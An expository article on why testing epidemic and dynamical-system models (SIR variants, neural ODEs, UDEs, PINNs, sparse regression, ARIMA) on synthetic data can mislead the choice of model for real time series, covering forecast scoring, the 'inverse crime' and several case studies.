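# How testing on synthetic data can mislead the choice of model for real time series

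## Time series, model families and how forecasts are scored

A time series is a record of one or more quantities at successive times, such as the deaths a city reports each week. Many kinds of model can describe and forecast a time series, and the best choice can depend on where the data came from. In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two epidemic models on simulated outbreaks and on the first COVID-19 wave in London. The conventional model forecast the simulated outbreaks more accurately, while the model built around a neural network made smaller errors on the London deaths.

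A change like this in the order of two models is a rank reversal. The simulated outbreaks were synthetic series, which a computer produced from a generator (the equations, parameter values and rule for adding noise) that the experimenters chose. The London deaths were an observational series, which people recorded without controlling what happened. The experimenters know everything about their generator, but nobody knows the equivalent for London in the spring of 2020. The London deaths also passed through an observation process, the steps by which true events become recorded numbers. For epidemics, this process includes testing, delay and under-reporting.

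### The SIR model and two variants

Epidemic modelling usually starts from the SIR model, which divides a population into compartments. $S$ is the share of people who are susceptible to infection, $I$ the share who are infected, and $R$ the share who have recovered and are immune. Three equations give the speed at which each share changes:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

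The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people whom one infected person would infect per unit of time if everybody else were susceptible. Infected people recover at rate $\gamma$, so the average infection lasts $1/\gamma$. The ratio $\beta/\gamma$ is the basic reproduction number $R_0$, the number of infections that one case causes in a fully susceptible population. Whatever leaves one compartment enters another, so the shares always add up to 1.

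In the doctoral thesis *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks*, which is about influenza, Morris (2024) simulated an SIR epidemic with $\beta = 2.0$ and $\gamma = 1.4$ per week. These values give an $R_0$ of about 1.43 and an average infection of five days. With 80% of people susceptible at the start, each case at first causes about $0.8 \times 1.43 \approx 1.14$ others, so infections rise. They peak when the susceptible share has fallen to $\gamma/\beta$, or 70%. A program called a solver computes the whole curve in small time steps. In the simplest method, each new value is the old value plus the step length times the current rate of change.

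The SEIR model adds a compartment $E$ for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. New infections enter $E$, and people move from there to $I$ at a rate $\rho$:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \beta S I - \rho E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \rho E - \gamma I$$

In the SIRS model immunity wears off. If it lasts for an average time $L$, people return from $R$ to $S$ at the rate $R/L$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I + \frac{R}{L}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I - \frac{R}{L}$$

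These seemingly small amendments change the curve a good deal. When Morris kept $\beta$ and $\gamma$ unchanged and added an exposed compartment with $\rho = 1.5$, the epidemic became less severe and lasted longer, and the SIR model could not reproduce its course. In their basic form, all these models also make the strong assumptions that people mix evenly, the population stays the same size, and the rates stay constant throughout the epidemic.

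### The model families

SIR, SEIR and SIRS are mechanistic models, which means that their equations state how the system works. The general form is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = f(u, t, \theta), \qquad y = h(u) + \text{noise}$$

Here $u$ is the state of the system (for SIR, the three shares), $\theta$ holds the parameters, and the observation function $h$ links the state to the measured quantity $y$. Fitting the model means searching for values of $\theta$ that bring its output close to the data. Often the data cover only some of the variables, which is called partial observability. For example, a health agency may count new cases every week without ever learning how many people are still susceptible.

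A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, has a neural network in place of the function $f$. A neural network is a flexible function with many adjustable weights, here written $w$. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, proposed the idea:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \mathrm{NN}(u, t, w)$$

The network in a neural ODE outputs a rate of change, and a solver adds up these rates over time to obtain a trajectory. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between the trajectory and the data. Unless the modeller builds in a restriction, a neural ODE for an epidemic may not keep the total number of people constant.

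Sometimes a modeller trusts part of an equation and not the rest. A universal differential equation (UDE) keeps the trusted terms and has a neural network for the others:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = f_{\text{known}}(u, \theta) + \mathrm{NN}(u, w)$$

Rackauckas, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning*, illustrated this with a predator and its prey. They imagined a scientist who knows the prey's birth rate and assumes that predators die off in proportion to their number, but does not know how the two populations affect each other. The network has to learn that interaction from the data. However, Persson, Fabrini and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Multiple Shooting for Robust Training of Neural and Universal Differential Equations*, warn that the network can also learn dynamics that the known terms should explain. One of their remedies is to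 penalise the size of the network's output.

Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) turn the arrangement round. The network's output is the state itself, as a function of time, and the equations enter through the quantity that training minimises, called the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{data error} + \lambda \times \text{equation error}$$

The data error is the average squared distance between the network's curve and the measurements. The equation error measures how far the curve's slope, at many chosen times, is from the slope the equations give. For an SIR model, it includes the average square of $dI/dt - \beta S I + \gamma I$, which would be zero if the curve obeyed the equation for $I$ exactly. When the weight $\lambda$ on the equation error is zero, training is ordinary curve fitting, and a large $\lambda$ pushes the curve towards a true solution of the SIR equations. Raissi, Perdikaris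 and Karniadakis introduced these networks in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (2017) to solve known equations, and used them in a companion paper, *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017), to discover equations from data.

Sparse regression aims at a written equation. Its best-known version, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), comes from *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015). The modeller supplies a list of candidate terms, and the method looks for the fewest that explain the rates of change:

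$$\dot{X} = \Theta(X)\,\Xi$$

$\dot{X}$ contains the estimated rates of change, $\Theta(X)$ the value of every candidate term at every time, and $\Xi$ the coefficients, most of which should be zero. For an epidemic, the candidate terms might be $1, S, I, S^2, SI, I^2$. If the data came from an SIR model, a successful fit for $dI/dt$ would give $SI$ the coefficient $\beta$, give $I$ the coefficient $-\gamma$, and drop the other four terms. The method requires that a short combination of the candidate terms can describe the system. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) calls this the method's central assumption. The method also requires good estimates of the rates of change. These usually come from a smooth curve drawn through the data points, so the points need to lie close together, as Rackauckas and colleagues note.

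Statistical forecasters do without a picture of the system altogether. The simplest is the autoregressive model, which *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) includes as a point of comparison for epidemic models:

$$y_t = a + \sum_{k=1}^{p} b_k\, y_{t-k} + \varepsilon_t$$

In an autoregressive model, the next value is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last $p$ values plus random noise. ARIMA, the standard extension, adds a weighted sum of recent random errors and can model the changes between successive values rather than the values themselves. Exponential smoothing is a related method that gives recent observations more weight than old ones.

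The families differ most in how much the modeller has to supply in advance. *Learning Dynamics with Neural Networks* (Köhn-Luque, Nardini and colleagues, 2025) orders the neural methods this way. A PINN needs the whole equation, with only parameter values left open, a UDE needs part of it, and a neural ODE needs none. Mechanistic models belong with PINNs in this ordering. Sparse regression is harder to place, because the modeller chooses a list of candidate terms but not a particular equation. If the right term is missing from the list, the method cannot recover it however much data it has, and *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) acknowledges that the choice of candidates typically reflects some knowledge of the system. ARIMA requires the modeller to assume only that the recent past carries information about the near future.

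Köhn-Luque and colleagues also distinguish between hard and soft constraints. The trajectory of a neural ODE or a UDE always solves the model's own equation, which is a hard constraint. A PINN's curve is under a soft constraint because it satisfies its equation only approximately, so it can deviate from the equation to fit the data more closely.

### Scoring a forecast

For forecasts that consist of a single number, two scores are common. With observations $y_1, \dots, y_M$ and forecasts $m_1, \dots, m_M$, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are

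$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} |y_i - m_i|, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (y_i - m_i)^2}$$

RMSE weighs large errors more heavily than MAE does. A model that is wrong by 10 deaths in each of four weeks has an MAE and an RMSE of 10. If it is exactly right for three weeks and wrong by 40 deaths in the fourth, its MAE is still 10 but its RMSE is 20.

Health agencies also want to know how sure a forecast is, so forecasters often give intervals: an 80% interval should contain the outcome four times out of five. The interval score judges an interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated level $1 - \alpha$:

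$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside the interval})$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives an 80% interval of 100 to 160 deaths, so $\alpha = 0.2$ and the penalty factor is 10. If 150 people die, the outcome is inside the interval and the score is the interval's width, 60. If 175 die, the outcome is 15 above the upper end and the score is $60 + 10 \times 15 = 210$. A more cautious model with an interval of 70 to 190 scores 120 in both cases, which is worse than the narrow interval's score if 150 die but better if 175 die. If the narrow interval had been a 90% interval, the penalty factor would have been 20 and the score for 175 deaths would have been 360.

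The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median forecast $m$. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for epidemic forecasting:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of intervals. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams in the United States, asked for 11, with levels from 10% to 98%. In the example above, using only the 80% interval and a median of 130 for both models, an outcome of 175 gives the narrow forecast a WIS of 29 and the cautious one a WIS of 23. The score is in the units of the data, here deaths, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error. It is also a proper score, so forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting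 anything other than what they believe. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, describes it as the de facto standard for probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology.

Even so, the choice of score can change which of two models ranks higher on the same data. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the other has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, ranks the wide forecast higher. WIS, where lower is better, ranks the narrower forecast higher, at 87.8 to 103.9, because it lay closer to the outcome.

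Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside the forecast intervals. For 90% intervals, it should be about 90%. Much lower coverage means the model is overconfident, while 100% over a long series suggests its intervals are too wide. Coverage alone is a poor guide to quality, because intervals can reach 100% by being too wide to be useful, so it is best read alongside other scores. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026), for example, reports RMSE, WIS, coverage and average interval width for 19 methods, including SIR, SEIR and ARIMA.

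An error of 50 deaths a week is large for a small town but trivial for a country, so forecasters often divide a model's score by that of a naive baseline, a forecast made with no knowledge of the system. Rama and colleagues use a baseline that repeats the last observed value at every horizon, meaning however far ahead the forecast looks. The model beats the baseline only if the ratio is below 1. The ratio depends on the baseline as well as the model. Rama and colleagues point out that it can fall at longer horizons even if the model's forecasts are getting worse, because the baseline's get worse faster. Studies also use different baselines. *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA, which is usually harder to beat than repeating the last value.

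### Forecasting from one date or from many

A prediction is a forecast only if the model had no access to the later data. The easy way to ensure this is to split the series once, fit the model to the early part and score it on the rest. Persson and colleagues did this with their real series, training on 70% of each and testing on the remaining 30%. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, calls this fixed-origin evaluation and explains that an outlier or a sudden shift in level near the split can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one.

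Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the exercise from successive dates. For example, the forecaster fits the model to weeks 1 to 4 and forecasts weeks 5 to 8, then adds week 5 to the data, refits the model and forecasts weeks 6 to 9, and so on. A 24-week series yields 17 starting dates and 68 forecasts, covering the rise, the peak and the decline. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) evaluates ARIMA and two other statistical forecasters this way on weekly hospital admissions, refitting them at every date. The 68 errors are not independent, since neighbouring forecasts share most of their data and many of their targets. Bracher and colleagues also recommend looking at each horizon separately, because the scores of long-range forecasts tend to vary more and can dominate an average.

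### Three goals for a model

All of these scores evaluate forecasts, but people also use models for other purposes. They may want to recover parameters, such as $R_0$, because the values inform decisions about vaccination, or to reconstruct hidden states, such as how many people were infected in a given week when only deaths were recorded. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) treats uncertainty about states and uncertainty about parameters as separate problems, because a parameter is fixed and an error in it affects the system in the same way at every moment.

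A model can forecast well in the short term even if its parameters are wrong. Early in an SIR epidemic, nearly everybody is susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - \gamma$. This rate is 0.6 per week for both $\beta = 2.0$, $\gamma = 1.4$ and $\beta = 1.0$, $\gamma = 0.4$. The two pairs give nearly the same forecast for the next few weeks, yet $R_0$ is 1.43 for the first and 2.5 for the second. The forecasts diverge later, because infections peak when 70% of people are still susceptible in the first case and 40% in the second.

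The goals differ even more under misspecification, a mismatch between a model's assumptions and the process that produced the data. One experiment in *Sequential Bayesian parameter-state estimation in dynamical systems with noisy and incomplete observations* (2025) deliberately fits a model whose equations differ from those of the generator. The estimates still follow the hidden states reasonably well, though less accurately around peaks and troughs. But the model's parameters no longer have true values to recover, because the data came from different equations.

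Each goal therefore needs its own test. *Deep Bayesian Filtering for Nonlinear Structural System Identification* (2026), a tutorial on models of vibrating structures, reports three results separately: how well a model reproduces a record it has been given in full, how well it forecasts from a short opening stretch, and how closely its estimates match displacements and velocities that no sensor measured. The last comparison is possible only because the data were simulated, so the true values are known. A model of an observational series can usually be checked only against later observations, which may themselves be inaccurate.

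## Why new methods are first tested on synthetic data

Someone who simulates an epidemic knows its transmission rate, how many people were infected each day, and how much noise was added to the data, so they can check a method's estimates against the true values. For this reason, researchers usually test a new method on synthetic series first, even if they built it for real ones. In *Universal differential equations for quantifying NF-κB—p53 signaling crosstalk*, Kaya, Kodragjini and colleagues (2026) used a universal differential equation to estimate how two signalling pathways in cells affect each other. They had laboratory measurements, but they also ran the method on synthetic data to check that it could recover a known interaction.

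### What a known truth makes measurable

The simplest quantity is parameter error. If the generator used $\beta = 2.0$ and a method estimates 1.8, the error is $-0.2$. A single error is weak evidence about the method, because different random noise would have led to a different estimate, so researchers repeat the test on many synthetic series. The average error is the method's bias. The share of its 95% intervals that contain 2.0 is their coverage, the same idea as for forecasts but applied to a parameter. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017), a tutorial for medical statisticians, treats bias and coverage as basic properties to check.

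Synthetic data also lets experimenters measure errors in hidden states. In a simulated SEIR epidemic, they can compute the RMSE of a model's estimate of $E$, the number exposed, even if the model received only the number infected.

A known generator also shows how far a forecast is from the best possible one. On average, the squared error of a forecast $\hat y$ has three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat y) + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

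The bias is the difference between the noise-free value and the forecast averaged over many possible training sets. $\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)$ measures how much the forecast changes from one training set to another, and $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is the noise in the new observation. Even a forecaster who knew the generator could not remove this noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, or 1% of the population, the best possible RMSE is also 0.01. A model with an RMSE of 0.013 has a squared error of 0.000169, of which 0.0001 is noise, so a better model could remove about 40% of the squared error.

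Nobody can compute any of these three quantities for real case counts. The estimates of $R_0$ for London in spring 2020 come from models with assumptions of their own. No agency counted the people who were exposed but not yet infectious. Measuring the noise directly would require observing the same week of the same epidemic many times with different random errors, and each week happens only once. If a forecast is off by 50 deaths, the error could come mostly from noise or mostly from the model. The forecast error itself can still be computed. Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, call prediction a notable exception to the rule that real data sets rarely come with known answers.

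Philipps, Schmid and Hasenauer (2025), in *Current state and open problems in universal differential equations for systems biology*, ran into these limits when they applied UDEs to real measurements of STAT5, a protein that enters the cell nucleus and changes which genes are active. They had only 48 data points and needed all of them for training, so they could judge the results only by their plausibility. This was enough to fault one UDE, which produced impossible negative concentrations. Another gave parameter values that differed from the published ones, but those were themselves estimates from an earlier model, so the difference does not show which set was wrong.

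A simulation also lets researchers change one factor and keep the rest the same. Philipps and colleagues did this with a model of glycolysis, the process by which cells break down sugar. They combined five amounts of data, from 8 to 61 measurements per variable, with four noise levels, from 5% to 35%. In each of the 20 settings, they trained a UDE from 10,000 starting points and picked the run that fitted the training data best. Forecasts were accurate only with plentiful data and little noise, as one would expect, but the chosen run did not get steadily better as the data improved. Comparing all the runs with the true solution showed that the best run in each setting did improve steadily, but that the fit to the training data was a poor guide to which run was best.

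Silvestri, Baldo and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of Universal Differential Equations for data-driven discovery*, isolated a smaller cause of error, the solver. They simulated 100 SIR epidemics without noise and used a UDE to recover $\beta$. The estimates improved as the solver's time steps became shorter, up to about ten steps per day. With real data, this error would have been mixed with errors from noise and from faults in the model.

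Changing one factor at a time can miss how the factors' effects combine. For example, sparse data might do little harm unless the noise is also high. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend testing all combinations where computing time allows, as in the grid of 20 settings for glycolysis. A researcher with a real series can vary some factors by deleting observations or adding noise, but cannot rerun London's epidemic with a different reproduction number.

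### Cost, privacy, repeats and comparability

Good real test cases are hard to produce. Building a biologically reasonable model from experiments takes years, as Neubrand, Rachel and colleagues (2026) point out in *1100 synthetic benchmark problems for dynamic modeling of cellular processes*. They generated 1,100 synthetic problems from 22 published ones. Among other changes, they multiplied each rate by a random factor between a half and two and drew new combinations of observed variables.

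Synthetic data can also avoid privacy restrictions. Sauer and colleagues note that if a hospital cannot release its records, researchers can still publish a generator fitted to them. Researchers can also repeat a simulation as many times as computing time allows, whereas a real event such as London's first wave of COVID-19 happens only once.

Standard synthetic examples also let researchers compare their results with those of earlier papers. Much of the work on sparse regression uses the same few, such as the Lorenz system (a set of three equations with chaotic behaviour) and the Van der Pol oscillator. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026) concede in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* that such benchmarks rarely match conditions in practice, where sensors are noisy and measurements are often sparse or irregular.

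Researchers can also choose what goes into a generator for convenience. Morris and colleagues reviewed a sample of simulation studies that one medical statistics journal published in 2015. Of the 97 that generated data from a parametric model, 69 took none of their parameter values from real data. These studies are over a decade old and come from a different field than epidemic forecasting, but they show how easily a simulation can be designed without using the data it is supposed to represent.

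### Testing the uncertainty estimates of UDEs

Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of uncertainty quantification in universal differential equations*, wanted to know which methods give a UDE trustworthy intervals. Their main tests use SEIR epidemics with a transmission rate that changes over time. In the "Pulse" scenario, the rate is 0.5 except between times 15 and 30, when it drops to 0.05, as it might during a temporary lockdown. In the "Waves" scenario it is

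$$\beta(t) = 0.4 + 0.3\cos\!\left(1.5\left(\sqrt{1+4t} - 1\right) + \frac{\pi}{4}\right)$$

This rate swings between 0.1 and 0.7 in waves that gradually lengthen, to imitate changes in behaviour and the arrival of new variants. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations* (2024), each simulation covers 130 units of time, enough for about five waves. It starts with 0.1% of people infected and 0.4% exposed.

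The researchers gave the UDE only 30 noisy measurements each of $I$ and $R$, and none of $S$ or $E$. They supplied the SEIR equations but not the values of the two constant rates, and used a small neural network to learn $\beta(t)$. They tried both Gaussian and negative binomial noise. The Gaussian noise had the same spread at every time, and in the earlier version's SEIR tests its standard deviation was between 0.01 and 0.05 of the population. Negative binomial noise suits counts that vary more than they would under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts. Including those for a third, simpler equation, there were eleven data scenarios.

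They then compared three ways of expressing uncertainty:

- An ensemble consists of many UDEs trained from different starting points. The researchers trained 10,000 candidates and kept those that fitted nearly as well as the best one.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws many sets of parameter values, with more draws from the more plausible regions.
- Variational inference approximates the distribution of plausible values with a simpler one, which is much faster to fit.

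In the Waves scenario with little noise, variational inference fitted the observed data well. But its estimates missed the true rate at which exposed people become infectious and the true noise level, and its intervals for the unobserved states were too narrow. The ensemble and MCMC intervals contained the true values. With real data, only the good fit would have been visible. Variational inference would also have looked attractive because it needed less computation. It took less than a day on one processor core, while the ensemble took 4 to 12 hours on 20 cores and MCMC took 5 to 7 days on 20.

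Schmid and colleagues could also restart the epidemic from a different point, with 80% of people susceptible, 10% exposed and 10% recovered. The MCMC intervals still contained the true curves, and the ensemble's intervals were much wider. However, the MCMC draws never properly settled on a stable distribution. The ensemble also could not estimate $\beta(t)$ precisely at all times, because when few people are infected or few are susceptible, the transmission rate hardly affects the data and many different values fit.

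The researchers kept the form of the model fixed and treated its bias as negligible, so the intervals cover only uncertainty about parameters. That assumption is reasonable for the SEIR tests, since SEIR equations produced the data. In a real outbreak the equations are at best roughly right, and the intervals leave out the resulting error.

### Comparing PINNs with a statistical method

*Are Statistical Methods Obsolete in the Era of Deep Learning?* (Wu, Yang and Kou, 2026) compares physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) with manifold-constrained Gaussian process inference (MAGI). MAGI starts with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, in this case smooth ones. It then narrows the distribution to curves that lie close to the data and whose slopes agree with the given equations at many chosen times. This produces a range of plausible curves and parameter values,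 while a standard PINN produces a single curve and a single value for each parameter. To keep the comparison fair, Wu and colleagues used only MAGI's averages.

The first test simulated an SEIR epidemic with $\beta = 2.0$, $\rho = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.2$. These values give an $R_0$ of 10 and imitate a highly contagious disease such as measles. The 100 simulated data sets differed only in their noise, which was about 15% of each value. Each had 41 observations from time 0 to 6, when infections were still rising, and the task included a forecast up to time 12. One version of the test included noisy measurements of $E$, $I$ and $R$, and the other left $E$ unobserved.

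The second test used the Lorenz system, which is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point grow until two trajectories no longer resemble each other. To test how well the methods estimated parameters and reconstructed trajectories, the researchers generated 100 data sets of 81 observations with 5% noise. They tested forecasts on another 100 data sets, each with 41 observations and only 0.05% noise, because no method could have forecast the system with 5% noise.

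| | SEIR, $E$ observed | SEIR, $E$ unobserved | Lorenz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to observed variables | Similar, apart from occasional PINN outliers | Similar | MAGI better |
| Estimate of hidden $E$ | – | MAGI better | – |
| Parameters | Similar for $\beta$ and $R_0$ | MAGI better for $\beta$, $\rho$ and $R_0$, similar for $\gamma$ | Mixed |
| Forecasts | MAGI better | MAGI better | MAGI better |

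With some settings, PINNs estimated one of the three Lorenz parameters more accurately than MAGI did. When $E$ was unobserved, MAGI also tended to overestimate $E$ and to forecast slightly too low values for $I$ and $R$.

The PINNs' worst failures on the Lorenz system were nearly flat lines. The system has points where nothing changes, so a flat line at one of them satisfies the equations exactly. A network can settle on such a line if training gives too little weight to the data, and the forecast period has no data to correct it.

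How far to trust this ranking depends partly on how the two methods were tuned. Wu and colleagues tried many PINN settings and, for each of five weights on the data, reported the one that came closest to the truth. This favours the PINNs and would be impossible with a real epidemic, where the true parameters and future states are unknown. MAGI's settings were mostly chosen automatically, but in the SEIR test with $E$ unobserved, one of MAGI's clearest wins, the researchers chose some by hand because neither method was reliable without such help.

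The 100 repeats also made it possible to check MAGI's 95% intervals for the SEIR parameters. These contained the true value in 89 to 94 of the 100 data sets, depending on the parameter and the test. If the real coverage were 95%, the count would typically differ from 95 by about two, so the intervals were probably a little too narrow.

Wu and colleagues think their findings support a long-standing belief that statistical and mechanistic models usually beat neural networks when the model's structure matches the process that produced the data. In these tests the match was exact, since both methods received the equations that had generated the data. The study is therefore good evidence about fitting a correct equation to sparse, noisy observations, but it is much less useful to someone whose equation may be wrong.

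### From a synthetic win to a choice of model

Readers with their own series are likely to conclude from such a study that they should use MAGI because it performed best. Sauer and colleagues use the term "domain of interest" for the real situations to which a simulation result should apply. Studies usually leave this domain unclear, and readers may then assume it is broader than it is. Sauer and colleagues also distinguish realism from practical relevance. A generator is realistic if it resembles some real process, but a set of generators is practically relevant only if it reflects the range of processes in the domain of interest. For example, an $R_0$ of 10 is realistic for measles, but a test that uses only that value has little practical relevance for someone who forecasts influenza.

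The step from "it wins on synthetic data" to "choose it for my data" rests on four assumptions:

1. The noise is similar. Schmid and colleagues drew each measurement error independently of the others, and Wu and colleagues judged the Lorenz forecasts on data with errors of one part in 2,000. Neither is a safe assumption for weekly case counts.
2. The observed variables are similar. PINNs and MAGI estimated $\beta$ and $R_0$ about equally well when $E$ was observed, but MAGI was clearly ahead when it was not. Reported cases are harder still, because they show newly detected infections and not how many people are currently infected or have recovered.
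3. The process is about as stable over time. In the SEIR test of PINNs and MAGI, all the rates stayed constant. In the UDE tests the transmission rate changed, but the researchers had put the neural network in exactly the right place to learn it.
4. The generator is close to the real process. In both studies' SEIR tests the models had the generator's own equations, which can favour some models over others. Simulations may also leave out the observation process, as Rama and colleagues did when they removed deaths and reporting delays from their synthetic outbreaks.

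A reader can check the second assumption before fitting a model, and past data give some idea of whether the first and third hold. The fourth is the hardest to check, because people test models on synthetic data partly to make up for not knowing the real process.

If an assumption fails, the ranking may still hold, but the synthetic test gives little reason to expect it to. Some results carry over better than rankings do. Variational inference gave misleading intervals even with the right equations and simple noise, so its intervals are unlikely to become trustworthy with wrong equations and messier data. A ranking is less likely to carry over because it depends on two models, and harder conditions may hurt one much more than the other. For example, the PINN lost on simulated outbreaks but made smaller errors on the London deaths.

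## How the generating equations favour models that share them

In the SEIR tests of UDEs, PINNs and MAGI, the models contained the equations that had produced the data. Researchers who work on inverse problems call this an inverse crime. Solving an inverse problem means working back from measurements to their causes, such as finding an object's shape from the sound waves it scattered or estimating $R_0$ from weekly deaths.

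### The inverse crime

David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term "inverse crime" in their textbook *Inverse Acoustic and Electromagnetic Scattering Theory* (1992). According to Wirgin's *The inverse crime* (2018), they warned of "trivial inversion" and wanted the program that creates the data to have "no connection" to the one that inverts them.

Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and $h$ the model's way of calculating a measurement. In an inverse crime, the data are $y = h(\theta^*) + \text{noise}$, and the method searches for a $\theta$ that brings $h(\theta)$ close to $y$. A nearly perfect answer, $\theta = \theta^*$, exists by construction. If $h$ leaves out something important about the world, the data leave it out too, so the omission doesn't hurt the method's performance. But real measurements come from an unknown process, and there may be no $\theta$ for which $h(\theta)$ matches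 them.

Wirgin works through a case with one parameter $p$ and one measurement $d$. Suppose the true relation is $d = a_1 p + a_2 p^2$, but the fitted model is the straight line $d = a_1 \hat p$. The estimate is then

$$\hat p = p + \frac{a_2}{a_1}\,p^2$$

If $a_2/a_1 = 0.5$ and the true value is 0.4, the estimate is 0.48, which is 20% too high. The error doesn't show in the fit, because the straight line reproduces the single measurement exactly. A test that used the straight line both to generate the data and to estimate the value would have returned 0.4 and made the method look exact.

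Wirgin nevertheless defends the practice in part, arguing that an inverse crime can expose problems that have more than one solution. Suppose $d = p - p^2$ is used both to generate the data and to recover $p$. A true value of 0.4 gives a measurement of 0.24, but so does 0.6, so the measurement alone cannot determine which is right. In a more physical example, Wirgin locates a mirror from one reflected wave and finds infinitely many positions that fit, spaced half a wavelength apart. A measurement at a second frequency rules out the false ones. The early phase of an SIR epidemic has a similar problem, because very different pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ produce almost the same growth. A modeller who fits an SIR model to simulated SIR data will discover this, and will know that real data of the same kind cannot distinguish those pairs either.

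The practice is also useful for finding programming errors. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods that map the electrical conductivity inside a body from measurements at its surface, treats a noise-free test with the same model as a natural first step. If the program fails that test, something is wrong with it. But success can mislead when researchers offer it as evidence of how the method will perform in practice.

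Avoiding the inverse crime takes more than a technical adjustment. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends generating the synthetic data with an independent model, or at least on a much finer grid. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a study of wave imaging, includes a check of this sort, in which a method trained on data from a very accurate solver was tested on data from two coarser ones. The scattering data differed by up to 10%, but the difference came from the numerical approximation and not from new physics. *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), on reconstructing asteroids' shapes, goes further and recommends noise with non-Gaussian elements and some random variation in how the surface scatters light. It also warns that inverse crimes lead to overconfident solutions and exaggerated resolution.

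For epidemics, shortening the solver's time step is equivalent to using a finer grid. This hardly changes the curve once the steps are short enough, but adding an exposed compartment produced an epidemic that Morris's SIR model could not reproduce. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* describes a test of 14 forecasting models on outbreaks from Covasim, which differs even more from an SIR model because it simulates individual people instead of compartments.

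An inverse crime may do less harm to a comparison than to an absolute score. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) makes this argument in its own defence. The researchers compared error measures for training networks to restore damaged images, and they created the training and test images with the same process. They expected a different process to lower the quality of all the results without changing the ranking of the error measures. The ranking held when they varied the amount of blur in the test images.

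That defence depends on the competing models having the same information about the generator. The image networks differed only in their loss functions, so none started with more information than the others. If one model contains the generator's equations and the other has to learn them from data, changing the generator removes an advantage that only the first model had.

### A UDE that received part of the answer

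The Lotka–Volterra equations describe a prey population $x$ and a predator population $y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\delta y + \gamma xy$$

Prey multiply at rate $\alpha$, predators die at rate $\delta$, and the two $xy$ terms describe what happens when they meet. Devgupta, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Machine Learning in Ecological Systems*, used this system to compare a neural ODE with a UDE. They set $\alpha = 1.5$, $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, started both populations at 1, and recorded 101 equally spaced points from time 0 to 10. The neural ODE had to learn both equations from these points. The UDE had the form

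$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha x - \mathrm{NN}_1(x, y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\delta y + \mathrm{NN}_2(x, y)$$

Devgupta and colleagues say they aim to uncover the equations without prior knowledge of the system. That fairly describes the neural ODE, but the UDE started with the correct growth and death terms and had to learn only the interaction.

The researchers first trained the models on smaller and smaller shares of the clean series. The neural ODE forecast the rest well with 50% of the data and fairly well with 40%, but failed with 35%. The UDE still worked with 35%, began to falter with 31% and failed with 30%.

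These thresholds differ by only five to ten data points, a smaller gap than the verdicts suggest. The length of the population cycle probably explains where they lie. With these parameters, one cycle takes about 4.1 units of time. The neural ODE therefore still worked when its training data covered almost a complete cycle, but failed when the data covered about 85% of one. It had no information about how the populations behave in the missing part. The UDE had two of the four terms built in, which apply throughout the cycle, and it still worked with data from about three-quarters of a cycle.

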